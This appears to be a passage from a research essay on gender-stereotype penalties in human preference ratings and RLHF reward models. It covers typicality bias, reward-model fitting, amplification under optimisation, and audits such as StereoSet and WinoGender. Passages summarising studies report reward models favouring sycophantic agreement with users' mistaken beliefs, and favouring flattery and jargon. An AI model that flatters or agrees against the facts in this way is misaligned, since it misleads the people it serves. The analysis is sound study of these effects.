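In both studies, a man in a female-typed role slowed readers down, while a woman in a male-typed role made no significant difference. The hiring audits had a similar asymmetry, with a larger penalty for men in female-typed jobs. Redl and colleagues suggest that social disapproval may cause some of the slow reading, rather than unfamiliarity causing both the slow reading and the penalty. Their male and female activities were about equally stereotyped, so they argue that readers slow down partly because people disapprove more of men who break gender norms. They didn't measure disapproval, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, slow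 reading can't serve as a pure measure of unfamiliarity.

The asymmetry is not universal either. In *The Interaction of Morphological and Stereotypical Gender Information in Russian* (2015), readers took longer to read passages with "she" after a male-typed noun (3,074 milliseconds) than after a female-typed one (2,592 milliseconds). *Strategic Processing of Gender Stereotypes in Sentence Comprehension* (2023) cites several studies in which sentences such as "The electrician taught herself" caused difficulty. Text about a female engineer may therefore slow some readers down, depending on the language and the wording.

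### Putting familiarity into the score

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that a taste for familiar text helps to explain why chat models give such similar answers, such as the same joke about coffee five times in a row. They call this taste typicality bias and add it to the score that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

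Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response and *r*<sub>true</sub> is how good the response really is. π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that a base model (a language model trained only to predict text) gives to the response. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two responses to the same prompt. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more predictable of two equally good responses.

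To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. In the 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the response that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

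The estimates of α make sense only with the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), because the regression used that average. The equation instead uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum over its tokens. For a 100-token response, the sum is 100 times the average.

Suppose the base model gives "he" four times the probability of "she" after "engineer". Changing "he" to "she" then lowers the story's total log-probability by ln 4, or about 1.39. In a 100-token story, that lowers the average per token by 0.014. Multiplying by α gives a penalty of 0.008 to 0.009, so about 50.2 raters in 100 would choose the man's story. The equation as written uses the total instead of the average. With an α of 0.57, that would give a penalty of 0.79, and about 69 raters in 100 would choose the man's story.

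Once a story has called the engineer "she", the base model gives "she" a high probability from then on, so further pronouns should add little. People seem to adjust in the same way. *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes* (2023) describes an eye-tracking study in which "herself" no longer caused difficulty if the sentence had already said that the electrician was a woman.

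Whole stories can differ much more than this. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used a base model to measure how predictable other models' short stories were. The table applies the two main estimates of α to some of the differences in predictability they found. The results are rough, since HelpSteer consists largely of answers from AI assistants and the studies used different base models.

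| Difference between the two texts | Gap in average log-probability | Implied penalty | Raters choosing the more predictable text, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pronoun in 100 tokens | 0.014 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Two ordinary stories by one model, chosen to differ in predictability | 0.18 | 0.10–0.11 | 53 |
| Average pair of stories from different stages of a model's training | 0.40 | 0.23–0.26 | 56 |
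| An ordinary story and one written with more random word choice | 0.77 | 0.44–0.50 | 61–62 |

Typicality bias therefore predicts almost no penalty when researchers swap only the pronouns. In ordinary preference data, a model writes each story freely, so a story about a woman may also have a less usual plot or setting. This unfamiliarity alone could produce a penalty as large as 0.2, the largest plausible fit penalty for a woman in a male-typed role.

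### Does equal correctness mean equal quality?

Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness and organisation, and the HelpSteer regression did not control for these qualities. Clumsy writing is both less predictable and less helpful, so a rater with no taste for familiar text would still tend to choose the more predictable answer. Some of α probably reflects these differences in quality.

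Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to create pairs of stories that differed only in predictability, but found it hard to separate predictability from quality. They had a model called Zephyr choose its words more randomly, then scored four of the resulting stories and four ordinary ones for coherence without knowing which were which. The ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5, while the more random stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. In one of the more random stories, a river "hasn't existed for centuries" although the map shows it.

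They also tried pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Two of the four less predictable stories they read scored only 1 and 2, but another was the best of the eight stories. Over both attempts, they preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. Eight pairs are far too few for an estimate, but they show how α could be positive even if raters cared only about quality.

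Length could also inflate α. If raters like longer answers, they will seem to like predictable ones, because longer texts tend to have a higher average probability. The opening words of a text are usually the hardest to predict, and they make up more of a short text. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that a one-word story, "Silence", scored as extremely surprising. They fixed this by showing the base model the prompt first, as Zhang and colleagues' equation also does, but some of the effect may remain.

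One bias could work in the opposite direction. Fluent statements seem truer, so raters may have given familiar-sounding answers higher correctness scores than they deserved. Matching on those scores would then pair a familiar answer with an unfamiliar one that was more accurate, which would make α too low.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports that, across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. This adds little evidence of a taste for familiar text, because good answers should be more probable than bad ones anyway, and some of the labels didn't come from people. Raters probably do have some taste for predictable text, but its strength, α, is uncertain and could well be smaller than 0.57. The HelpSteer analysis didn't examine stereotypes, so it cannot show how raters react when a response describes a counter-stereotypical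 person.

### Unfamiliar people

Averaging over tokens may understate how unfamiliar a story seems to a reader. The word "she" is one token and has little effect on the average, but it makes the engineer a woman for the whole story, and a reader who finds that odd may find it odd throughout. On this view, raters dislike an unfamiliar combination of person and role, which word probability measures poorly.

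Schubert, Körner and colleagues (2017), in *Open-Minded Midwifes, Literate Butchers, and Greedy Hooligans*, tested this idea in six experiments with German students. They described people by an occupation or social type and five traits, sometimes replacing a typical trait with an untypical one, such as "open-minded" instead of "caring" for a midwife. Both traits are positive, so if students liked the open-minded midwife less, the likely reason would be that the trait was less typical of midwives.

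For types that people feel strongly about, such as midwives and hooligans, consistency had no detectable effect on how much participants liked the person. Two larger experiments, with about 200 participants each, then tested types that people feel neutral about, such as butchers and detectives. Participants slightly preferred consistent people, but only under the most favourable conditions. Schubert and colleagues conclude that inconsistency does not seem to affect judgements of stereotyped people substantially.

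This is the most direct evidence against familiarity as a strong cause of any penalty. But it concerns traits that don't fit an occupation, and a gender that doesn't fit may be more noticeable. Schubert and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which participants met partners in person and preferred those who were typical of their social group.

Difficulty can matter more when people have to categorise others. In *Johnny Depp, Reconsidered* (2016), Owen, Halberstadt and colleagues showed students faces that blended a man's features with a woman's. Before rating each face's attractiveness in the first study, half the students classified it as male or female, and the rest just pressed a key when they saw it. Only the students who had classified the faces by gender rated the blended ones as less attractive, and the time they took to decide statistically accounted for the lower ratings.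 The difference between the two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), but a second study, in which some students classified the faces by race instead, found the same pattern.

Here familiarity becomes harder to separate from social judgement. The students may have had nothing against androgynous people, but they still rated them lower because of their gender. The effect should be weaker for a female engineer, since readers can easily tell that she is a woman, and might be stronger for a character whose gender is unclear.

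### Do models learn a taste for the predictable?

If raters favour predictable text, training on their choices should teach a model to favour it too. Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for this effect in two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which have public versions from each stage of training: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version then trained on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Each version wrote short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

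Training made the writing more predictable. When scored by a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those of the OLMo-2 base model, and the trained Zephyr versions' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising. Training hardly changed which stories the models judged to be better. No trained version's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data are compatible with growth of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

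In the HelpSteer estimates, α is 0.57 to 0.65, which means that, near an even split, raters become 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to choose a text for each unit of average log-probability in its favour. The highest upper bound on how much training added to any judge's preference for predictable text was 6.9 points per unit, less than half as much. The comparison is loose, because a model's probability of choosing a story isn't the same as a share of human raters, and there were only ten prompts. Each pair also contained stories from different stages of training, so a preference for later models' work could hide a preference for predictable writing.

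The timing also counts against preference data as the main cause of predictable writing in these two families. Nearly all of the drop in surprise came when the models were trained to imitate examples, before preference training. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising than the base model's after the imitation stage and 24.0% less surprising after the preference stage. But the preference stage did have an effect by another measure, since stories from it were more familiar to each family's fully trained model than stories from the imitation stage.

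Training a model to imitate people doesn't have to narrow its output. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained models on survey answers and on people's solutions to coding tasks. With enough examples, the variety of the models' output moved towards the variety in the data, whether it had started too low or too high. A model that writes nearly every engineer as a man may therefore have learned from narrow examples, or from too few, so its output is weak evidence about what raters like.

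These results don't rule out typicality bias in human raters. The judges were language models with 7 billion parameters, and which text they preferred depended on the question. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which of two texts was more creative, one version of Zephyr chose a story with its words shuffled over the intact story 87% of the time. People would not make that mistake, but a rater told to reward originality may well score a counter-stereotypical engineer higher than a rater told to reward clarity would.

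### Results that would separate the two explanations

When two versions of a story differ by one pronoun, typicality bias of the size Zhang and colleagues measured would produce a penalty so small that detecting it would take about half a million judgements. If a study of a few thousand judgements found a penalty, the average probability of the words could not be the reason.

Even then, raters might dislike unfamiliar combinations of person and role. The tests in the table also address this possibility, and each needs texts that raters consider equally good when they can't see the group cue.

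| Test | If raters prefer what is familiar | If raters penalise the mismatch with a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Give the engineer an equally improbable trait that has nothing to do with a social group, such as keeping bees | The penalty is about the same | The penalty is smaller or absent |
| State in the prompt that the engineer may be either Daniel or Maria | The penalty shrinks, because both are now expected | The penalty remains |
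| Add a scene that proves the engineer's skill | The penalty does not shrink | The penalty shrinks if it came from low expectations |
| Make the engineer more forceful, with wording that is just as predictable | The penalty does not change | The penalty grows for women only, if it came from disapproval |
| Ask raters to reward originality | The penalty shrinks or reverses | Disapproval remains |

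Researchers can use a base model to check that the bees are as improbable as the woman, but they should ask people too, since a model's probabilities only approximate what a rater expects. In the second test, naming both Daniel and Maria may prompt some raters to try to look fair, which would also shrink the penalty.

Both causes may operate at once, and an experiment could measure them together by varying the wording and the engineer's gender separately. One story would exist in four versions, with plain or unusual wording and a male or female engineer. If ℓ is a text's average log-probability per token, the gap between two versions is

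$$r_A - r_B = (q_A - q_B) + \alpha(\ell_A - \ell_B) - \delta(m_A - m_B)$$

where *q* is quality, δ is the fit penalty and *m* is 1 for a counter-stereotypical text, as before. Changing the wording moves ℓ a great deal and leaves *m* alone, while changing the pronoun does nearly the opposite, so the raters' choices can reveal α and δ separately. In existing preference data the two often change together, and a regression could easily credit one with the effect of the other.

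## When would a reward model learn the penalty?

Suppose raters do have the bias, and choose the story about the male engineer 55% of the time when two stories are equally good. A reward model trained on their choices can learn a fit penalty of about 0.20 if three conditions hold. The training data must contain enough pairs that differ in the engineer's gender. The reward model must be able to represent the mismatch between gender and job. The stories about women must not differ in quality from the stories about men in a way that the reward model misses. If any condition fails, the learned penalty may be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

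### From a 55% preference to a penalty of 0.20

Let Δ be the score of the man's story minus the score of the woman's. Averaged over the raters' choices, the training loss for the pair is

$$L(\Delta) = -0.55\,\ln\sigma(\Delta) - 0.45\,\ln\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − 0.55. Training lowers the loss until the slope reaches zero, which happens when σ(Δ) = 0.55, so

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

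Since the stories are equally good, the whole gap is the fit penalty, δ.

The slope also measures how strongly the data push the scores apart. When training starts with equal scores, a 55:45 split gives a slope of −0.05, whereas the slope would be −0.5 if every rater had chosen the man's story. The 55:45 split therefore pushes the scores apart a tenth as strongly, and it stops doing so once the gap reaches 0.20.

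A reward model gives each story a fixed score, so one that had learned a penalty of exactly 0.20 would score the man's story higher in every matched pair, even though 45% of the raters chose the woman's. The share of matched pairs in which the stereotypical version scores higher is therefore a poor measure of the penalty's size, because it can reach 100% when the raters have only a mild preference.

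### What the training data must contain

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed how reward models come to favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their mathematics applies to any feature that an output either has or lacks. They point out that a gap between the average scores of outputs with and without the feature can come only from mixed pairs, in which one output has the feature and the other doesn't.

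Mixed pairs may be scarce. A dataset of 100,000 pairs might include 1,000 pairs of stories about someone in a male-typed job. If the model that wrote them made 5% of those characters women, two such stories drawn at random would differ in gender 9.5% of the time, giving about 95 mixed pairs. The standard error of δ estimated from *n* evenly matched pairs is roughly 2/√*n*, or 0.21 here. If the true penalty were 0.20, the estimated penalty would be zero or negative (a preference for women) about one time in six, and 0.40 or more about equally often. If half the characters were women, there would be 500 mixed pairs and the standard error would be 0.09.

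A reward model can make up for some of the scarcity by generalising from surgeons and pilots to engineers, but what it generalises depends on the features it uses. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of male-typed and female-typed jobs, and raters choose the stereotypical gender 55% of the time in both. A reward model that used only the character's gender would learn no penalty, because raters would choose men and women equally often overall. A model that used gender and job together could learn a penalty of 0.20 for both female engineers and male nurses. Most reward models should be able to represent this combination, because they usually start as language models trained on a lot of text about who does which job.

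Quality is harder to deal with, because the stories in ordinary preference data aren't matched for it. If the stories about women are worse by 0.10 in some respect that raters notice but the reward model can't detect, the model will attribute the difference to gender and learn a penalty of about 0.30. If they are better by 0.20 in the same respect, the model's scores will show no penalty, even though raters still apply one.

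### Raters who disagree

A pool of raters rarely leans one way. Suppose 60% of them choose the man's story 60% of the time, and the other 40% choose the woman's story 60% of the time. The man's story then wins

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

of the comparisons, and δ is ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. Each rater has a preference worth 0.41 in one direction or the other, but most of it cancels. The result depends heavily on whom the developers hire.

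| Raters who lean towards the man's story | Pooled choices for the man's story | Learned δ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.41 |

The penalties cancel only if both kinds of rater judge the same kinds of prompt. If one group mostly rated adventure stories and the other mostly rated domestic ones, the reward model could learn a penalty of up to 0.41 against women in adventure stories and against men in domestic ones. An audit that averaged over all stories might find no penalty.

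When raters disagree about the same pair of stories, the reward model fits the pooled share of choices. When results vary from pair to pair, a sufficiently flexible reward model gives each story its own score, and Shapira and colleagues show that the gap between the groups then follows the average log-odds rather than the average win rate. Suppose ten stories about women each face a story about a man, and the stories about men are all equally good. Nine of the stories about women lose narrowly, 45:55, and the tenth wins 90:10. Raters have chosen the story about a man in 50.5% of the comparisons, but the stories about women score 0.04 higher on average, because the one large win outweighs the nine narrow losses in log-odds. A cruder reward model that could learn only a single adjustment for gender would learn a penalty of 0.02 against the stories about women, so the same ratings can produce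 opposite biases in different reward models.

### What fills the gap when contrasts are rare

If the preference data contain almost no mixed pairs, they don't correct any associations the reward model already has with female engineers. Those associations come from the language model it was built from, which learned them from ordinary text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how long such associations last. They had ten leading open reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The base language models showed the same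 difference before any preference training.

To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. In further runs of different sizes, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

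The result is suggestive because gender stereotypes also concern agency and communion. But the test scored isolated words as answers to questions about values. A reward model that gives the word "success" a high score might score a successful woman higher than, lower than or the same as a successful man. The experiment is good evidence that associations from pretraining can outlast preference training, but it doesn't show which of those associations concern female engineers.

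The number of relevant pairs probably matters more than dataset size. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every response containing a list or bold text from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. For each format, they tested the model on 200 pairs of responses that were identical except that one had the formatting. Then they trained it again with a few extra pairs in which the formatted response always won.

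| Extra pairs, as a share of the dataset | Lists preferred | Bold text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

For lists, the smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, was enough to create a clear bias. The original data contained nothing to oppose it. (The slight preference for bold text with no such examples may come from the base model, though with 200 test pairs it could also be partly luck.) By contrast, Christian and colleagues used much larger datasets that were not designed to compare agency with communion, and these shifted the inherited preference slowly.

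A reward model would learn preferences about female engineers more slowly than these, since Zhang and colleagues' extra pairs were unanimous. It would take about 1,000 pairs split 55:45 to produce the same initial gradient as 100 unanimous ones. A list is also much easier to detect than a mismatch between a character's gender and job. Still, 1,000 relevant pairs is not implausible in a dataset of several hundred thousand, especially if the reward model generalises across jobs.

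### Do biases in the labels reach the scores?

Experiments on style suggest that a mild lean in ordinary preference data can be enough for a reward model to learn it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset that Skywork AI used for its reward models. When only one of two responses used jargon, the labels favoured that response 54.4% of the time, almost the same lean as in the engineer example. When only one was a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. These are gaps of 0.18 and 0.64 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

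The team then rewrote responses to add jargon, lists, padding, flattery or vagueness while trying to keep everything else the same. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data tended to prefer the altered versions. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models magnify small imbalances in their data. The opposite signs of the correlations show that the reward models had learned something other than what people wanted. The difference in size is less informative, because a reward model gives each response a fixed score and so chooses far more consistently than a group of people. If people chose the response with jargon 55% of the time, the correlation would be 0.10. A reward model that fitted those choices perfectly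 would choose that response every time, giving a correlation of 1, without having magnified the imbalance.

Confounding may explain why the signs differ. In ordinary data, jargon may appear more often in answers from models with better knowledge of the subject, so a reward model can learn to score jargon higher when raters were rewarding knowledge. In the rewritten pairs the knowledge stayed the same, and people liked jargon less than they had appeared to in the training labels. A reward model could learn to prefer male engineers in the same way, even if no rater had that preference, if the models that wrote better answers in its data also happened to make more of their engineers male.

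*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on gender. The researchers gave language models a description of a person and two job openings, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and the other in one where at most 10% are. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The researchers took AI-generated preference labels and flipped a growing share of those that went against the stereotype. If the original labels had been evenly split, flipping a tenth of the counter-stereotypical ones would have produced a 55:45 lean toward the stereotype.

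Standard reward models learned the bias. Gaebler and colleagues used them to select responses for training a policy, and as they added more bias to the labels, the policy recommended stereotypical jobs substantially more often. The bias also spread to film recommendations for men and women, a task the labels had not covered. Results were similar for all three language models they tried.

They also tested a reward model that couldn't represent the bias directly. It scored each response on 89 criteria and took a weighted sum of the scores. One criterion measured whether an AI treated comparable people differently because of their gender, but none recorded which gender had benefited or whether the result fitted a stereotype. The same biased labels had little effect on policies trained with this reward model. The comparison confirms that bias in the labels affects the trained policy much more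 when the reward model can represent it.

The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary RLHF. The bias was artificial, an AI supplied the labels, and the reward models learned from 200 cases built around the contrast being tested. In a general dataset, thousands of unrelated prompts would dilute that contrast. Steering a woman away from a job also differs from marking down a story about her, though a reward model would learn both through the same loss.

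*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) measured both raters' stereotypes and a trained model's behaviour. In the study, 857 Americans rated the competence and warmth of eight social groups, then judged whether posts about those groups were hate speech. For each extra point a group received for competence on an eight-point scale, raters labelled about 3% more of the posts about that group as hateful. Their stereotypes therefore seem to have slightly affected their labels.

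The link from those labels to a trained classifier is weaker than the title implies. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained their classifier on labels from 18 other people, whose stereotypes they had not measured. They instead estimated stereotypes from word associations in English text, and found that the classifier made more errors about groups that the text associated less with warmth and competence. But they counted an error whenever the classifier disagreed with its annotators' majority label, so a classifier that copied its annotators' biases perfectly would have made no errors. Associations inherited from pretraining, or inconsistent labels for some groups, explain the pattern at least as well as stereotypes learned from raters.

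Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, reports that finished reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, but this preference could come from the labels or from pretraining. Separating the two requires an experiment that changes one and keeps the other fixed, as Gaebler and colleagues did by changing the labels and Christian and colleagues did by changing the base model.

### How training can enlarge a small penalty

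A penalty of 0.20 is minor in any single comparison, but it can matter much more once developers train a policy to maximise the score. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a known formula for the policy that best balances a high score against the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

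Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the starting model gives to output *y*, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that starting model. A small β means strong optimisation.

Suppose that stories about women and men have the same distribution of scores apart from the penalty. Training then multiplies the odds of a female engineer by exp(−δ/β). If the starting model makes 30% of its engineers women, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. With δ = 0.20 and β = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.67, so the odds fall to 0.29 and the share to about 22%. If β is 0.1 instead, the multiplier is 0.14 and the share falls to about 5%.

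| Starting share of women | Penalty δ | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 30% | 0.20 | 26% | 22% | 5% |
| 30% | 0.08 | 28% | 27% | 16% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 4% | 3% | 0.7% |

The top row shows that the enlargement comes from stronger optimisation. Raters chose the woman's story 45% of the time, and with β = 1 and a starting model that writes men and women equally often, the policy also writes 45% women. Stronger optimisation turns the raters' slight preference for men into a large majority. With no pull towards the starting model, the policy would write only men. Xiao and colleagues make the same point with raters who split 51:49.

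Real training may run at a β of 0.1 or lower. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 for Direct Preference Optimization and began at 0.01 for a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm. These values can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the ratio of δ to β is what matters and different projects use different score scales.

Training would also not reach the optimum shown in the right-hand column. If the scores of stories for one prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would write stories that score, on average, ten standard deviations above the starting model's. A more attainable level of optimisation is to write 16 stories and keep the one with the highest score. On the same assumptions, that would reduce the share of women from 30% to about 23%, close to the result for β = 0.5.

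Stronger optimisation also makes the direction of the change less certain, because the change depends more on the very highest scores. Shapira and colleagues show that the exact shift depends on the average of exp(r/β) in each group, which a few very high-scoring outputs can dominate. In the bell-curve example with β = 0.1, a spread of scores only 2% wider for the women's stories would cancel the whole penalty. At β = 0.5, the same difference in spread would offset only a fifth of it. The prediction that women's stories become less common is therefore most reliable when optimisation is mild.

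Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy. They took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed had the higher average score. When the researchers sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose with the number of samples on these questions and fell on the others. The average gap in scores therefore predicted whether agreement would rise or fall, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with stereotypes.

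The starting model can also keep a group rare even when the reward model has no bias. With δ = 0, a policy that began with 30% women stays at 30%, even though raters would be equally happy with either gender. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the starting model almost never produces one kind of output and the trained policy therefore almost never does either, whatever share of raters would choose it. In their experiments with two older models, the starting model often gave one of two sampled responses nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They compared individual responses, which can differ greatly in probability because one is longer, so the imbalance between all stories about men and all stories about women should be less extreme.

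It could still be large enough to outweigh the raters. Suppose they preferred the stories about women 55:45 and the reward model learned this preference perfectly. With β = 1, a policy that started with 1% female engineers would finish with 1.2%.

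## What do audits of text reward models show?

Reward models are much easier to study than human raters, because anyone who can run one can compare its scores for thousands of pairs of outputs. Researchers have done this with image reward models, as in *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), and with text reward models. The results show which outputs reward models favour, regardless of whether the models learned those preferences from people.

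*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, by Gayane Ghazaryan and Esra Dönmez (2026), is the audit that tests stereotypes most directly. They scored pairs of texts with 27 models, of which 16 were dedicated reward models and 11 were policies trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), whose probabilities also imply a score for any text. They analysed five well-known reward models more closely. On a separate test of everyday morality, these five scored an action that followed a social norm above one that broke it in 88–95% of pairs, so general incompetence is unlikely to explain their results on stereotypes.

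### Turning stereotype tests into pairs

Ghazaryan and Dönmez adapted two existing datasets. In one of them, StereoSet, each item pairs an opening sentence about a member of some group with three possible continuations. For the opening "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotypical continuation is "He came here illegally", the anti-stereotypical one is "He is a legal citizen", and the unrelated one is "The knee was bruised". The reward model received the opening as the user's message and each continuation as a possible reply, with no instructions. There were 2,123 pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical replies: 976 about race, 827 about professions, 242 about gender and 78 about religion.

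WinoGender has sentences about people in 60 occupations, such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash", with versions that use "he", "she" or "they". Each comparison between two pronouns used 240 matched pairs. The StereoSet replies are less closely matched because they also differ in wording and tone.

For each model, the audit counted how often each kind of reply won and took the logarithm of the ratio:

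$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{\text{share of pairs won by the anti-stereotype}}{\text{share of pairs won by the stereotype}}$$

The reward model ArmoRM-8B had a value of −0.687 on the gender pairs. Since exp(0.687) is about 2, it scored the stereotype higher roughly twice as often as the anti-stereotype, or in 67% of pairs.

Both this number and the fit penalty, δ, are in log-odds, but this number reflects how often the stereotypical reply scores higher, while the penalty is the size of a gap between two scores. Suppose a model subtracts 0.20 from every counter-stereotypical reply. If the two replies in a pair also differ in score for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1, the stereotypical reply scores higher in about 58% of pairs. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, it scores higher in about 98%. The 67% therefore can't be compared with the 47 to 55 raters in 100 that the hiring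 evidence suggested for the engineer stories.

### Opposite biases cancel in the total

The table converts the audit's log-odds into the percentage of StereoSet pairs in which the stereotypical reply scored higher.

| Reward model | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 64 | 58 | 43 | 40 | 51 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 67 | 61 | 46 | 46 | 54 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 63 | 61 | 44 | 44 | 53 |
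| InternLM2-7B | 52 | 48 | 33 | 33 | 41 |
| Eurus-7B | 64 | 60 | 50 | 42 | 55 |

Skywork-8B's nearly neutral total in the last column combines opposite preferences. The model favoured the stereotype in 154 of 242 gender pairs (64%) and 478 of 827 profession pairs (58%), but in only 418 of 976 race pairs (43%) and 31 of 78 religion pairs (40%). The total is 1,081 of 2,123 pairs, or 51%, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss a clear preference for gender stereotypes.

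The same preference appeared across the wider pool. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured the gender stereotype, 12 significantly favoured the occupational stereotype, and none significantly favoured the anti-stereotype in either category. On race, seven models favoured the stereotype and seven favoured the anti-stereotype.

The gender result is the closest match to a lack-of-fit penalty in any of these audits, since counter-stereotypical text got lower scores and the direction was consistent. The match is only partial because the groups in StereoSet include mothers and mathematicians, and many items concern what a group is like, not whether its members suit a job. A reply that contradicts the stereotype of a mathematician doesn't create a mismatch between a person's group and their role.

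A preference for predictable text could also produce this result, because the stereotypical reply is often the more predictable one. The audit didn't measure predictability, so it can't distinguish this preference from a penalty for not fitting the stereotype.

The results for race may differ because reward models penalise insults more than stereotypes, and many racial stereotypes are openly offensive. The continuation about the professor is an accusation, and another StereoSet item calls an Arab man a probable terrorist. A reward model that has learned to penalise harmful text should score both low, however predictable they are. Stereotypes about mothers or mathematicians are often milder, so the model would penalise them less.

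The test items are another weakness. When it mentions StereoSet, Elle's earlier audit of reward models cites Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues' 2021 inventory of pitfalls in fairness benchmarks. The professor example shows one such problem. "He is a legal citizen" is an odd thing to say about a professor unless someone has questioned it, so the supposedly anti-stereotypical reply also brings the stereotype to mind. A low score for that sentence need not mean that the model disfavours Hispanic citizens.

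### Why the two gender tests disagree

On WinoGender, six of the 16 reward models favoured the male version, four favoured the female version, and six showed no significant preference. Skywork-8B scored "he" higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-7B scored "she" higher in 65%. ArmoRM-8B had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet, but on WinoGender it scored "she" higher in only 51% of pairs.

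The two tests measure different things, although Ghazaryan and Dönmez describe the results as a disagreement about the same bias. Averaging over equal numbers of male-typed and female-typed jobs cancels a fit penalty and leaves only a general preference for one gender. StereoSet counts stereotypes about women and men together, so the general preference roughly cancels and the fit penalty remains.

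ArmoRM-8B's even split on WinoGender doesn't show that it is free of a fit penalty. A model that scored "he" higher for 30 male-typed occupations and "she" higher for 30 female-typed ones would be as stereotyped as possible, yet its overall result would also be an even split. It would also get a perfect score on the audit's consistency index, which is the gap between the percentage of occupations where a model favours women and the percentage where it favours men.

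In addition, 120 of the 240 WinoGender pairs do not indicate the worker's gender, because the pronoun refers to someone else. In the technician example, "she" would be the customer. The other 120 pairs include only two for each of the 60 occupations.

A better test would relate each model's preference in those 120 pairs to the share of women in the occupation, as Galos and Coppock did with employers. Lack-of-fit theory predicts that "she" will score higher as that share rises. The audit reports only averages over occupations, so its WinoGender results are evidence against a general penalty for women but don't show whether there is a penalty for women in male-typed jobs.

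The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9% and 32% of the WinoGender choices. Skywork-8B's preference for "he" fell from 73% to 61% of pairs, while ArmoRM-8B went from an even split to favouring "he" in 59%. Some choices are close to arbitrary. Scoring the same pairs again with a different batch size (the number of texts a computer processes at once) changed 2–20% of them, because tiny rounding differences could reverse which text scored higher.

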